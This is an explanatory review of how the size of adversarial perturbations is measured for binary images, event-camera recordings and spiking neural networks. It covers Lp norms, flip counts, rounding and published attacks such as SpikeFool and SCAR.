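# Measuring the size of adversarial perturbations in binary, event-based and other discrete data

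## What a perturbation measure is for, and what event data look like

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while the correct answer stays the same. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have since produced them for malware detectors and for networks that process the output of event cameras, a kind of motion sensor. Almost any model fails if its input changes enough, so an attack is only interesting when the change is small. Papers therefore rank attacks partly by the size of the change they need.

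The standard measures of perturbation size for photographs are the Lp norms, a family of vector lengths. They work poorly on black-and-white images, event-camera data, text and graphs. Researchers who attack models of such data count changed entries, report percentages, limit how far events may move in time, or borrow distances from neuroscience and text processing. The resulting numbers are often hard to compare.

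Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition. Let C(x) be the label the model assigns to input x, and C\*(x) the correct label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an input x′ that is close to x and has C(x′) ≠ C\*(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for a close x′ with C(x′) = t. Both depend on how closeness is measured, and Carlini and Wagner add that each domain needs its own distance. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, instead require the noise to be small enough that a person can still classify the input correctly. The two definitions agree only if inputs that are close under the chosen distance also look alike to people.

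### A limit set in advance, or a result reported afterwards

Researchers use a size measure in two ways. One is to fix a budget ε, the largest perturbation that the attack may make. The attack then maximises the model's error on x + δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original input, δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ is its size. The score is the attack success rate, the share of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack that it misclassifies after it.

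Researchers can also set no limit and search, input by input, for the smallest δ that changes the model's answer. The result is then the size of δ, and papers usually report its mean or median. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) points out that a success rate at a fixed limit can't be converted into a mean or median size, or the reverse. Suppose one attack succeeds on 90 percent of inputs when it may change up to 200 entries, and another has a median of 120 changed entries. The median shows only that the second attack succeeds on half the inputs at a limit of 120. At 200, its success rate could be anything from 50 to 100 percent, so these scores don't show which attack is stronger.

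The full list of smallest changes is more informative than its median because it gives the success rate at every budget without another run of the attack. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) makes this argument for minimum-norm attacks. The distances are still only upper bounds, because a better search might have found a smaller change, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers*. A poorly chosen measure also does more harm when the attack minimises it than when it sets a budget, because the search reduces only what the measure counts and leaves everything else unrestricted. If the measure is the number of altered pixels, for instance, each altered pixel can go all the way from black to white.

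### What small size is supposed to stand for

The perturbation budget ε stands in for three things. A small ε is supposed to mean that people will not notice the change, which matters wherever a person might look at the input. It is also supposed to ensure that the correct label has not changed. If an attacker adds strokes to a handwritten 1 until it really is a 7, a model that answers "7" has made no mistake. Finally, ε is a rough measure of what the attacker needs, since a small change should require little effort or little access to the system. In *Time Is All It Takes*, a paper on attacks that only move camera events in time, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) justify their budgets partly by what the sensor hardware makes plausible and partly by the power they assume the attacker has.

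A perturbation can be small for one of these purposes and large for another, as two attacks in Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision*, show. The first, SpikeFool, adds and removes individual camera events. In the best cases it needs fewer than a hundred extra events over 200 milliseconds, which is a tiny change by count. But the attacker must know the model, compute the change offline, and then alter the data between camera and network with fine precision in space and time. The second attack uses adversarial patches, which are blocks of events that push the model towards a chosen label. A patch adds far more events, and anyone who replayed the recording would presumably spot it. However, it requires less access than SpikeFool because it works on recordings the attacker has never seen, and an attacker might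 be able to produce one by placing a flickering light in front of the camera. The researchers inserted their patches digitally and did not build such a light.

### The Lp norms and the axioms of a metric

Write an input as a list of n numbers and let δᵢ = x′ᵢ − xᵢ be the change to entry i. The Lp norm of the perturbation is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and four members of the family matter in practice:

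- L0: the number of entries with δᵢ ≠ 0
- L1: Σᵢ |δᵢ|, the sum of absolute changes
- L2: √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), ordinary Euclidean length
- L∞: maxᵢ |δᵢ|, the largest single change

If four grey pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 change by 0.1, 0, −0.3 and 0, the perturbation has an L0 count of 2, an L1 size of 0.4, an L2 size of about 0.32 and an L∞ size of 0.3. Even for images, these measures depend on conventions that need to be stated. Carlini and Wagner report distances on the 0-to-1 scale, so switching one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1, not 255. For colour images, they count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. Counting colour values separately could give up to three times as many changes for the same image.

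A distance d is a metric if it satisfies three rules for all inputs x, y and z. It is never negative, and d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x = y. It is symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). The L1, L2 and L∞ distances are metrics. So is the L0 count, also known as Hamming distance, although it is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change would double a norm but does not change the L0 count.

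The rules have practical consequences for attacks. If a measure gives two different inputs a distance of zero, an attacker can swap one for the other and the measure will count no change. Symmetry means that inserting something counts as much as deleting it. The triangle inequality guarantees that the total change from two successive perturbations is no larger than the sum of their sizes. A metric can still be a poor model of human perception, since people may well notice an added flash more readily than a missing one.

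### Why photographs ended up with Lp

An ordinary digital photograph stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, and a change of one level is too small to see. Neural networks can still fail when many pixels change by this amount. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large image classifier, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. An L∞ budget of 1/255 describes such changes well because it allows every pixel to change by an amount too small to see.

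Szegedy and colleagues used the L2 norm in the original work, while Goodfellow and colleagues argued for L∞ and Papernot and colleagues for L0. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for all three because earlier work suggested that Lp norms approximate human judgement reasonably well. But they wrote that "[n]o distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity", declined to say which was best, and left the search for a better one to others.

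The convention then spread largely by imitation. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) includes a survey of 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason. It also reports a behavioural study in which no value of p matched what people perceived. Several alternatives also failed, including earth mover's distance and distances between the internal representations of neural networks.

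Lp norms can misjudge how noticeable a change to an image is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives two examples. Shifting a photograph by a pixel or two changes nearly every value, so the Lp distance is large, yet hardly anyone will notice. Erasing a few important edges can alter what people see even though the Lp distance stays small.

Learned distances do better but have limits. LPIPS compares two images through the internal activations of a trained image network, and in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) one version of it correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with how noticeable people found a range of adversarial images. This result is in tension with the 2019 finding on network representations. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) also shows that imperceptible perturbations can often overturn the results of such distances.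 A learned distance may therefore measure perturbations fairly well but do poorly when an attack targets the distance itself.

A tight Lp budget is a usable test for photographs because people will hardly see a change that moves no pixel by more than a level or so, although they would also miss many changes that exceed the budget. This reasoning depends on very small steps being available, and a binary entry has none because it can only change from 0 to 1 or back.

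### How an event camera works

An ordinary camera reads out all its pixels at a fixed rate, say 30 times a second. In an event camera each pixel works alone. Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, describe the mechanism. The pixel stores the logarithm of the light intensity, L, at the moment of its last event, and compares the current value with it continuously. When the difference reaches a threshold C, the pixel emits an event and stores the new value:

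L(x, y, t) − L(x, y, t − Δt) = p·C

Here Δt is the time since the pixel's previous event, and the polarity p is +1 if the pixel has become brighter and −1 if it has become darker. An event consists of the pixel position (x, y), the time t and the polarity p, and event data are a list of such events.

Typical cameras have thresholds between 10 and 50 percent of the illumination. With a threshold of 20 percent, a pixel whose light doubles emits three events, at 1.2, 1.44 and about 1.73 times the original intensity. Under steady light, most events come from moving edges, and a still scene produces almost no events. *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026) gives a typical timestamp resolution of one microsecond.

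That precision is only partly achieved in practice. Thresholds differ from pixel to pixel and fluctuate over time, and all pixels share one output line, which can saturate and disturb the timing of events leaving the chip. Real recordings therefore contain spurious, missing and late events even without an attack, and some authors use this noise as a guide to what a realistic perturbation would be.

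An attacker can insert an event, delete one, flip its polarity, or move it in space or time, but cannot change its brightness by one percent, because an event has no brightness value. Moving existing events in time without adding or deleting any is called retiming.

### From a list of events to a grid

Most neural networks need arrays as input. *A Systematic Survey on Event Camera Representation Learning* (2026) still describes converting event recordings into arrays as a central challenge of the field. The common method is to divide the recording into T time bins and give each combination of polarity, pixel and bin its own cell, which produces a T × 2 × height × width array. An integer grid stores the number of events in each cell, while a binary grid stores 1 if the cell contains any events and 0 otherwise.

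Suppose a single pixel emits "brighter" events at 2, 14 and 17 milliseconds, and the bins are 10 milliseconds wide. The integer grid has the values 1 and 2, and the binary grid has 1 and 1. If an attacker deletes the event at 17 milliseconds, only the integer grid changes. Moving the event at 14 milliseconds to 11 changes neither grid. Moving the event at 2 milliseconds to 12 changes the integer grid to 0 and 3 and the binary grid to 0 and 1. The same three edits would affect the grids differently with other bin widths.

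According to Yu and colleagues, attacks on integer grids usually have an L∞ budget, as is common for images, while attacks on binary grids usually have an L0 budget. Two papers that use the same recordings may therefore report perturbation sizes in different units if one converts the recordings to integer grids and the other to binary grids.

### What a spiking neural network does with the events

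Many models for event data are spiking neural networks, whose units exchange all-or-nothing pulses over time. Each unit keeps a running total V, its membrane potential. Xu and colleagues write the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" version as

V[t] = α·V[t−1] + Σᵢ wᵢ·Sᵢ[t] − ϑ·O[t−1]

Sᵢ[t] is 1 if input i pulses at step t and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that input. The factor α, at most 1, is the share of the potential that carries over from one step to the next. If V[t] reaches the threshold ϑ, the unit emits a pulse (O[t] = 1), and the last term lowers its potential by ϑ at the following step.

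Whether such a unit fires depends on when its input pulses arrive. Suppose α = 0.5, ϑ = 1 and the input weight is 0.7. Pulses at steps 1 and 2 bring the potential to 0.7 and then to 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, so the unit fires. If the second pulse arrives one step later, the potential peaks at 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875 and the unit does not fire, despite receiving the same number of pulses. Without the leak (α = 1), it would fire in both cases, one step later in the second. The networks of Büchel and colleagues have non-leaky units, while those of Yu and colleagues have leaky ones. This is one reason why conclusions about timing from one study may not apply to the other.

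On an ordinary computer, the network processes the grid one time bin per step. Neuromorphic chips, which implement spiking units in hardware, process events as they arrive, so an attack computed on a grid must first be converted back into a list of events. Büchel and colleagues did this for 777 attacked gesture recordings. The attack's success rate was 93.28 percent in simulation and 88.05 percent on the chip. They suspect that the chip dropped some events when many arrived at once, and note that converting bins back to events loses information.

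### N-MNIST and DVS Gesture

N-MNIST, one of two datasets that recur in this literature, is an event-camera version of MNIST, the standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. In *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015) showed each digit on a monitor while motors turned the camera through three 100-millisecond movements along a triangle. Each recording covers 34 × 34 pixels and contains on average 2,084 "brighter" and 2,088 "darker" events. Yu and colleagues divide each recording into ten time bins, which with both polarities gives a grid of 10 × 2 × 34 × 34, or 23,120 cells. Büchel and colleagues use 60 bins and get 138,720 cells, at least about 97 percent of which are empty in an average recording.

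The number of events in an N-MNIST recording gives some information about the digit. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier that received only the total count was right 26.5 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. An attack that adds many events therefore changes a quantity related to the label, while one that only retimes events leaves the count unchanged.

Amir, Taba and colleagues (2017) introduced DVS Gesture in *A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System*. They recorded 29 people making 11 hand and arm gestures in front of a stationary background under three kinds of lighting, which gave 1,342 examples of about six seconds each. The camera has 128 × 128 pixels, so a grid with ten bins has 10 × 2 × 128 × 128 = 327,680 cells.

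Event timing matters more for recognizing the gestures than for recognizing the N-MNIST digits. Every N-MNIST digit was recorded with the same camera movement, and Büchel and colleagues could train their digit network on events summed over the whole recording. *Making Every Event Count* (2025) notes that the timing of events has little to do with the class in N-Caltech101, which Orchard and colleagues recorded in much the same way. The gestures are real movements, and some of them, such as clockwise and counterclockwise arm rotations, differ mainly in the order of events. A clockwise rotation played backwards would look much like a counterclockwise one. A large enough change to the timing of a gesture's events can therefore change its correct label, even if no events are added or deleted.

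## Why Lp norms lose their meaning on binary and sparse data

On a binary grid every entry is 0 or 1, so an attacker can change an entry only by +1 or −1. If k entries change, k of the terms |δᵢ|ᵖ in the formula for the Lp norm equal 1 and the others equal 0, whatever the value of p. The norm reduces to

‖δ‖ₚ = (1 + 1 + … + 1)^(1/p) = k^(1/p)

so L1 equals k, just as L0 does, and L2 equals √k. As p increases, k^(1/p) approaches 1, and L∞ equals 1 for any change at all. On the N-MNIST grid with ten time bins, which has 23,120 cells, the sizes are:

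| Cells changed | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| 23,120 (all) | 23,120 | 23,120 | 152 | 1 |

For photographs, the choice of p matters because it determines how a few large changes compare with many small ones. A perturbation with an L2 size of 1 could be one pixel going from black to white, or 10,000 pixels each changing by 0.01. On a binary grid, a perturbation of that size is always one flipped entry. L0, L1 and L2 all rank perturbations in the same order there, and an L2 budget of 20 is the same as a limit of 400 flips.

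The choice of norm can still affect averages. Suppose attack A needs 100 changes on one input and 900 on another, while attack B needs 450 on each. B is better by mean count (450 against 500), but A is better by mean L2 size (20 against 21.2). The order changes only because L2 takes the square root of each count. Readers therefore cannot recover the mean count from a paper that reports only a mean L2 size for binary data.

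### An L∞ budget allows nothing or everything

L∞ fails more badly than the other norms because it does not count how many entries change, which leaves no useful budget for binary data. With a budget below 1, no entry of a binary grid can change, so every attack has a success rate of zero. With a budget of 1, every entry can change, and the attacker may replace a recording of a 7 with a recording of a 1. That changes the correct label, so the budget no longer serves any of the purposes researchers have for it.

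In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) study sponge attacks, which make a spiking network use more energy without changing its answer. They say that an Lp limit on binary input reduces to an L0 limit on the number of flips, and they call L0 the natural budget for such input. The reduction holds for every finite p, but not for L∞.

Other statistics can also reduce to little more than a count of flipped entries. To keep the perturbation small, their attack penalises the variance of the difference between the original and altered grids. If the attacker adds *a* events and removes *r* events on a grid of *n* entries, that variance is (*a* + *r*)/*n* − ((*a* − *r*)/*n*)². On N-MNIST, divided into 300 bins, the attack flips about 5,494 of 693,600 entries. The first term is then about 0.0079 and the second at most about 0.00006, so the variance equals the share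 of flipped entries to within one percent.

### Small changes vanish when the attacker rounds them

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error would rise if each input entry increased slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest, moves every entry by ε in the direction that raises the error. Applying it to a binary grid with ε = 0.3 and clipping the results to between 0 and 1 turns every 0 into 0 or 0.3 and every 1 into 0.7 or 1. Rounding to the nearest whole number then restores the original grid.

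With ε = 0.6, a 0 that moves up becomes 0.6 and rounds to 1, and a 1 that moves down becomes 0.4 and rounds to 0. If the gradient is non-zero everywhere and points into the allowed range for half the cells, 11,560 of the 23,120 cells in the N-MNIST grid flip, compared with none at ε = 0.3.

The number of flips is often lower in practice because many gradients in spiking networks are zero, but FGSM cannot change an input at all when its entire gradient is zero. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* that the entire gradient was zero at the first step for 130 of 500 N-MNIST recordings, or 256 of 500 when they trained the network with a different error function.

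Rounding to binary values removes every change smaller than 0.5 and enlarges every bigger one to 1. A perturbation that changes 100 entries by 0.2 has an L2 size of 2 before rounding and 0 afterwards. One that changes 15 entries by 0.51 has an L2 size of 1.98 before rounding and 3.87 afterwards. A size measured before rounding may therefore describe a perturbation that no longer exists, or understate the real one by almost half.

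The same problem occurs with ordinary photographs, even though their steps are much finer. Image files store colour levels as whole numbers, but most attacks search among real numbers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 35 attack methods, and the researchers judged that rounding affects 29 of them. They also ran 20 published tools and checked whether the adversarial images still worked after conversion to whole levels. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half.

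How much rounding reduced an attack's success rate depended on how the attack chose its steps. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fell from 100 to 10 percent, and that of DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the model's prediction changes, fell from 100 to 23 percent. BIM, a repeated version of FGSM that moves pixels by whole levels, stayed at 100 percent. Attacks that minimise a norm tend to stop just past the point where the prediction changes, which probably explains why a rounding error of half a level can make them fail. Carlini and Wagner had expected only a slight loss from rounding, but they based this on handwritten digits, and these three tests used photographs.

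FGSM's default ε of 0.3 corresponds to 76.5 colour levels, but 8-bit images store only whole levels. When Bu and colleagues set ε to 76/255 instead, rounding no longer lowered the attack's success rate, and the rate barely changed from the default setting. They used different models and datasets for different tools and warn against ranking the tools by these results, but each comparison before and after rounding uses the same tool on the same images.

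Rounding an 8-bit image pixel to the nearest level moves it by at most 1/510 of its range, but rounding a binary entry can move it by half its range, which is 255 times as much. Bu and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the distance between images after rounding their pixels to whole numbers, not before. This argument is stronger for binary grids because rounding can change their entries more.

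### Rounding during the search

Rounding only at the end wastes most of the search, so several attacks on event data round as they go. SpikeFool, by Büchel and colleagues, adapts an image attack that uses DeepFool. It rounds its result at every iteration and keeps all values between 0 and 1. It also sets a minimum size for each DeepFool step, because the steps shrink as the input approaches the point where the answer changes, and a tiny step may not push any unit over its firing threshold. The attack succeeded on 12.9 percent of 100 N-MNIST recordings without this minimum, and its success rate was over 99 percent with it.

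Büchel and colleagues also reimplemented an earlier gradient attack by Marchisio and colleagues. It changed a median of about 32,300 entries on N-MNIST, nearly a quarter of their 138,720-cell grid, while SpikeFool changed 256. Büchel's group suspects that the earlier attack does so badly because it lacks bounds and rounding. They did not test this by adding those features, so other differences between the attacks may also contribute.

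Even an attack that rounds correctly may pick the wrong entries. A gradient describes the effect of an extremely small change, but a binary entry can only change by 1. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun and colleagues (2025) therefore use the gradient only to select candidate entries. They then flip each candidate, run the network again and record how much its error actually changes.

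Some attacks keep a hidden real-valued copy of the perturbation, and the budget reported in a paper may apply to that copy. When Büchel and colleagues trained networks to resist attacks, they generated the training examples with an L∞ budget of 0.5 and accumulated the gradients at full precision. This budget would forbid every change if it applied to the binary values. As a limit on the hidden values, it lies exactly at the rounding threshold and does not determine how many events change. They sensibly measured the networks' robustness by the number of events that SpikeFool had to change.

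### Integer grids: one event per cell is a huge budget

A cell in an integer grid can change by more than 1, so L0 no longer determines the other norms as it does for binary data. Adding five events to one cell gives an L0 count of 1 but an L1, L2 and L∞ size of 5. An L∞ budget can therefore limit how much each cell changes, instead of only forbidding all changes or allowing any. This is similar enough to the budget for photographs that researchers have used it for integer grids too.

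An attacker needs an L∞ budget of at least 1 to add a whole event to an integer grid, and that budget lets them add one to every cell, including all the empty ones. In a photograph, by contrast, changing every pixel by one level is invisible.

Yu and colleagues report that 400 events make up 14.2 percent of the total on their 23,120-cell N-MNIST grid, which implies that roughly 2,800 cells are occupied and about 20,300 are empty. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 1 can add an event to every empty cell. An average recording has 4,172 events, so filling these cells brings the total to about 24,500, nearly six times the original number. The perturbation has an L1 size of 20,300 and an L2 size of about 142, but its L∞ size is 1, the same as for a single extra event.

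The attacker can also remove one event from each occupied cell, and the L∞ size is again 1. This deletes about two thirds of the recording and empties every cell that held a single event.

L∞ ranks these perturbations in the wrong order. Adding five events to one cell has an L∞ size of 5, five times the size of adding one event to each of the 20,300 empty cells. This happens because event data are sparse, with most cells empty and most of the others holding one or two events. A change of one is therefore as large as a typical value, and a perturbation can make that change in thousands of cells.

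An L∞ budget below 1 is too small to change a whole event count. Lun and colleagues attacked integer grids from CIFAR10-DVS, a set of event-camera recordings of small photographs, with L∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, which are common for images. If a cell holds a plain event count, 8/255 is about three hundredths of an event, and rounding to whole events would remove the entire perturbation. Rescaling the grid so that its fullest cell equals 1 would not help much. A change of one event would fit within the budget of 8/255 only if the fullest cell held at least 32 events, and within 2/255 only if it held at least 128.

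At 8/255, the attacks succeeded on up to 46 percent of the inputs. This shows how sensitive the network is to small changes in its input array, but not that anyone could produce a recording with the same effect, because an event camera cannot emit a fraction of an event.

### What papers report in practice

As is usual, Lun and colleagues use L∞ budgets for integer grids and L0 budgets for binary ones, with L0 limits of 200 and 800 changed entries. Raptis and Stratigopoulos set no fixed limit and report the number of flips the attack made.

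Liang and colleagues measured the average L2 size per point, (1/N)·‖x′ − x‖₂, where N is the number of points. In one set of tests, they counted an attack as a failure if this average reached 0.08. On a binary grid, the formula becomes √k/N, where k is the number of flipped entries. Their N-MNIST grid has 15 time bins and 34,680 entries. If N is the number of entries, flipping all of them gives an average of only 0.0054, so no attack could reach the 0.08 limit. Yet they found that the limit made targeted attacks on N-MNIST less successful, so they must have calculated something else.

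The limit has at least two plausible interpretations. If N is the number of pixel positions, 1,156, it allows 8,552 flips, about a quarter of the grid. If the limit applies to the square root of the average squared change over all entries, √(k/N), it allows 221 flips. The same published number could therefore describe a very loose limit or a fairly tight one. With photographs, readers could at least check such a number against their sense of a small change in brightness, but with binary data they need the number of flips.

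### Attacks made before the data become spikes

Lp norms are still meaningful for some attacks on spiking networks. Many experiments with these networks start from ordinary photographs, which an encoder turns into a sequence over time. An attacker who alters the photograph before encoding changes real numbers, so an Lp norm measures the change as well as it does for any other image classifier.

Two encoders are common. Direct coding feeds the same real-valued photograph to the network at every time step, and the network's units produce the first spikes. Poisson coding makes the input binary. At each step, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and emits a spike if the pixel's intensity exceeds that number, so brighter pixels spike more often.

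Xu and colleagues used direct coding and restricted their experiments to ordinary photographs, partly because adding real numbers to binary event data would break the format. Liang and colleagues attacked both kinds of data, flipping entries in event recordings and changing pixel intensities in photographs before the random sampling. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that creates an adversarial image for a conventional network and then applies Poisson coding to it.

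Under Poisson coding, an Lp norm on the photograph can be a better measure than a count of flipped spikes. For example, raising a mid-grey pixel's intensity from 0.5 by 8/255 adds about 0.5 spikes on average over 15 time steps. But two encodings of the unaltered pixel with different random numbers differ in 7.5 of the 15 steps on average. A flip count would mostly measure this randomness unless the researcher used the same random numbers for the original and altered versions.

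The same Lp budget can have very different effects depending on how the input is encoded. Lun and colleagues attacked two spiking networks of the same type on small photographs from CIFAR-10, using the same gradient method and an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 99.8 percent of inputs with direct coding and 39.7 percent with Poisson coding. The Poisson-coded network was also much less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 77 percent against 95 percent, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference.

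This distinction matters for Raptis and Stratigopoulos's claim that their attack cannot be directly compared numerically with SpikeAttack, the only earlier sponge attack of this kind that they know of. SpikeAttack adds a real-valued perturbation to a photograph before Poisson coding. They argue that applying it to binary input would require thresholding, which destroys the gradient signal it relies on.

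The conclusion is right for the published numbers, because one attack's size is given as a limit on changes in pixel intensity and the other's as a count of flipped events, and no fixed factor converts between them. The paper's reason is less convincing. Its own attack also thresholds a real-valued perturbation at 0.5, and gets around the loss of gradients by ignoring the threshold when calculating them. Someone could presumably adapt SpikeAttack in the same way and then compare flip counts on the same recordings, although the adapted version would be a new attack rather than the published one.

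The defence of Lp norms does not apply to an attacker who alters an existing event recording, because there is no real-valued image left to change. It could apply to an attacker who controls the light reaching the camera, but a limit on the change in light would not limit the number of events in any simple way. If a pixel emits an event when its light changes by 20 percent, a pixel whose light has risen by 19 percent since its last event needs only one percentage point more to emit another, while the same extra light on a pixel that has just fired produces no event.

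## Counting changed entries, and why equal counts are not equal changes

On a binary grid, the L0 count is an exact whole number, and anyone who has the original and the altered input can check it without access to the model. It also counts flips, the only kind of change the attacker can make. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, call it a natural measure for black-and-white images and state the attacker's problem as

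minimise F(x′)_y over all x′ in {0,1}^d, subject to ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ k

where d is the number of pixels, k is the budget and F(x′)_y is the model's confidence in the correct answer y. An exhaustive search is out of the question. A 784-pixel MNIST digit offers about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to flip exactly seven pixels.

### The fewest flips are not the least visible ones

Software that reads cheques, licence plates or invoices often converts the image to black and white first. Balkanski and colleagues built two attacks on such software that need only the model's confidence scores. The simpler one, Vanilla-SCAR, tests the effect of flipping each pixel, flips the one that most reduces confidence in the correct answer, and repeats until the model errs or the attack reaches its limit on flipped pixels. This keeps the number of flipped pixels low, but it leaves isolated pixels that contrast with their surroundings.

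The main version, SCAR, is meant to flip only pixels on the edge of a stroke, where at least one of the eight surrounding pixels has the opposite colour. It also saves queries by first trying the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that had a large effect in the previous round.

The researchers attacked 100 black-and-white MNIST digits, ten from each class. Against a convolutional network with 99 percent accuracy, Vanilla-SCAR succeeded on 80 percent of the digits by flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels. SCAR needed slightly more flips, but its flips are harder to see in the published examples because they only make a stroke a little thicker or rougher. *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise* (2020) compares edge changes in MNIST digits to bad handwriting, and flips elsewhere in the background to scattered noise.

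Vanilla-SCAR is therefore the better attack by count, but SCAR's changes are probably harder to see. Balkanski's group did not test visibility on people, so nobody knows how much the edge rule helps. Studies of photographs suggest that people do not judge changes by count. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, changes that participants could only just notice had very different L0 counts. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) reports that a single changed pixel was often invisible but sometimes easy to see.

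Changes with equal counts can also affect the model very differently. Balkanski and colleagues attacked Tesseract, an open-source text reader, with images of 100 printed four-letter words, and counted a success only if Tesseract read a different English word. Flipping one pixel was enough for about half the words. But on the word "idle", flipping most of the pixels made Tesseract more confident of the correct reading.

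They also attacked commercial software that US banks use to read cheques. An attack succeeded only if the software misread the amount in figures and the amount in words as the same wrong sum, which happened on 19 of 111 cheques. When the software was confident of the wrong sum, the attack had flipped an average of 11.8 pixels in the figures and 14.9 in the words. A dozen flipped pixels are specks on a cheque image about 1,000 pixels wide, but they could form a new stroke on an MNIST digit, which is 28 pixels wide. If an image is enlarged so that every pixel becomes a block of four, an alteration that looks the same has four times the L0 count.

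### Two theorems about how many flips a classifier can resist

Balkanski and colleagues prove that some classifiers resist many flips, which means that no attack can promise to fool every classifier with a small count. Their first theorem says that for d pixels and m classes, there is a linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after any

d/4 − √(2d · log m)/2

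flips. With 784 pixels and ten classes, this is about 166 flips, or a fifth of the image. The proof chooses m random patterns of black and white pixels and assigns each image to the pattern it matches best. Random patterns tend to differ in nearly half their pixels, and for these values some choice exists in which every two differ in at least 332. An attacker who starts from one pattern must flip about half of those pixels to reach another class.

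The second theorem is about random images, in which every pixel is equally likely to be black or white. For at least one two-class linear classifier, changing the predicted class of a random image from either class takes at least √d/8 flips on average, where d is the number of pixels. For 784 pixels, this bound is 3.5 flips. The classifier labels an image by whether more than half its pixels are white. The number of white pixels in a random image usually differs from half by an amount proportional to √d, and the attacker must flip about that many pixels to change the label. The average difference is about 0.4√d, or 11 pixels, so the theorem's bound is well below the actual average.

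There is also an upper limit on the flips needed for random images. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, show that if a classifier gets 1 percent of random binary inputs wrong, then for large inputs of n entries, about 1.17√n flips are enough on average to turn an input into one it gets wrong. For 784 pixels this would be about 33 flips, and the bound they prove for every input size gives 43. They count an error when the model's answer differs from the correct label of the altered input, while Balkanski and colleagues count any change in the answer. The two results therefore limit slightly different quantities, but both grow with the square root of the input size.

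If an image grows from 28 × 28 to 280 × 280 pixels, it has 100 times as many pixels but √d is only ten times as large, so the share of a random image that an attacker has to change falls to a tenth. The first theorem guarantees resistance proportional to the number of pixels, but only for one especially well-protected image in each class.

Neither theorem describes a useful digit classifier, because the protected images in the first are random speckle and the classifier in the second cannot recognize digits. Diochnos and colleagues also point out that their limits do not cover the distributions that produce real images. Still, the theorems show that a count measured on one model guarantees nothing about another. Seven flips were usually enough for the network in the experiments, but 165 would not be enough for the protected images in the first theorem.

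### A small count can change the correct label

A classifier should resist every change of up to a certain number of entries only if none of those changes alters the correct answer. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this with MNIST digits and people recruited online. They changed about 4 percent of the pixels, roughly 31 of 784, to mislead both people and a neural network. People then identified the original digit only 3 percent of the time.

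Two unaltered digits from different classes can differ in fewer pixels than some perturbation budgets allow. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST for the nearest pair of digits from different classes, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair by L0 count was a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels. A classifier that kept its answer under every change of up to 63 pixels would get one of them wrong. Both studies used greyscale digits, so the counts may differ for black-and-white versions.

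In practice, models that resist small perturbations can also miss small changes that alter the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), researchers made small changes to MNIST digits that were meant to change the correct label, and asked 40 people to classify the results. Models that better resisted ordinary adversarial perturbations agreed with people less often on these digits.

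An attack can also be counted as successful when it changes which digit people see. When Büchel and colleagues ran SpikeFool on black-and-white MNIST, it added a stroke that closed the upper left part of a 7, and the network classified the image as a 9. The digit looked like a 9 to people too, so the classification was arguably correct.

### Additions and deletions

The L0 count weights added and deleted events equally. However, an attacker might be able to add events just by putting a light in front of the camera, while deleting particular events probably requires control of the data.

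On N-MNIST, SpikeFool added 214 events and removed 7.6 per recording on average, or about 28 additions per removal. This ratio may reflect how empty the grid is, rather than show that additions are more effective. An average recording occupies at most 4,172 of the grid's 138,720 cells, so an attack that flipped cells at random would make at least 32 additions per removal.

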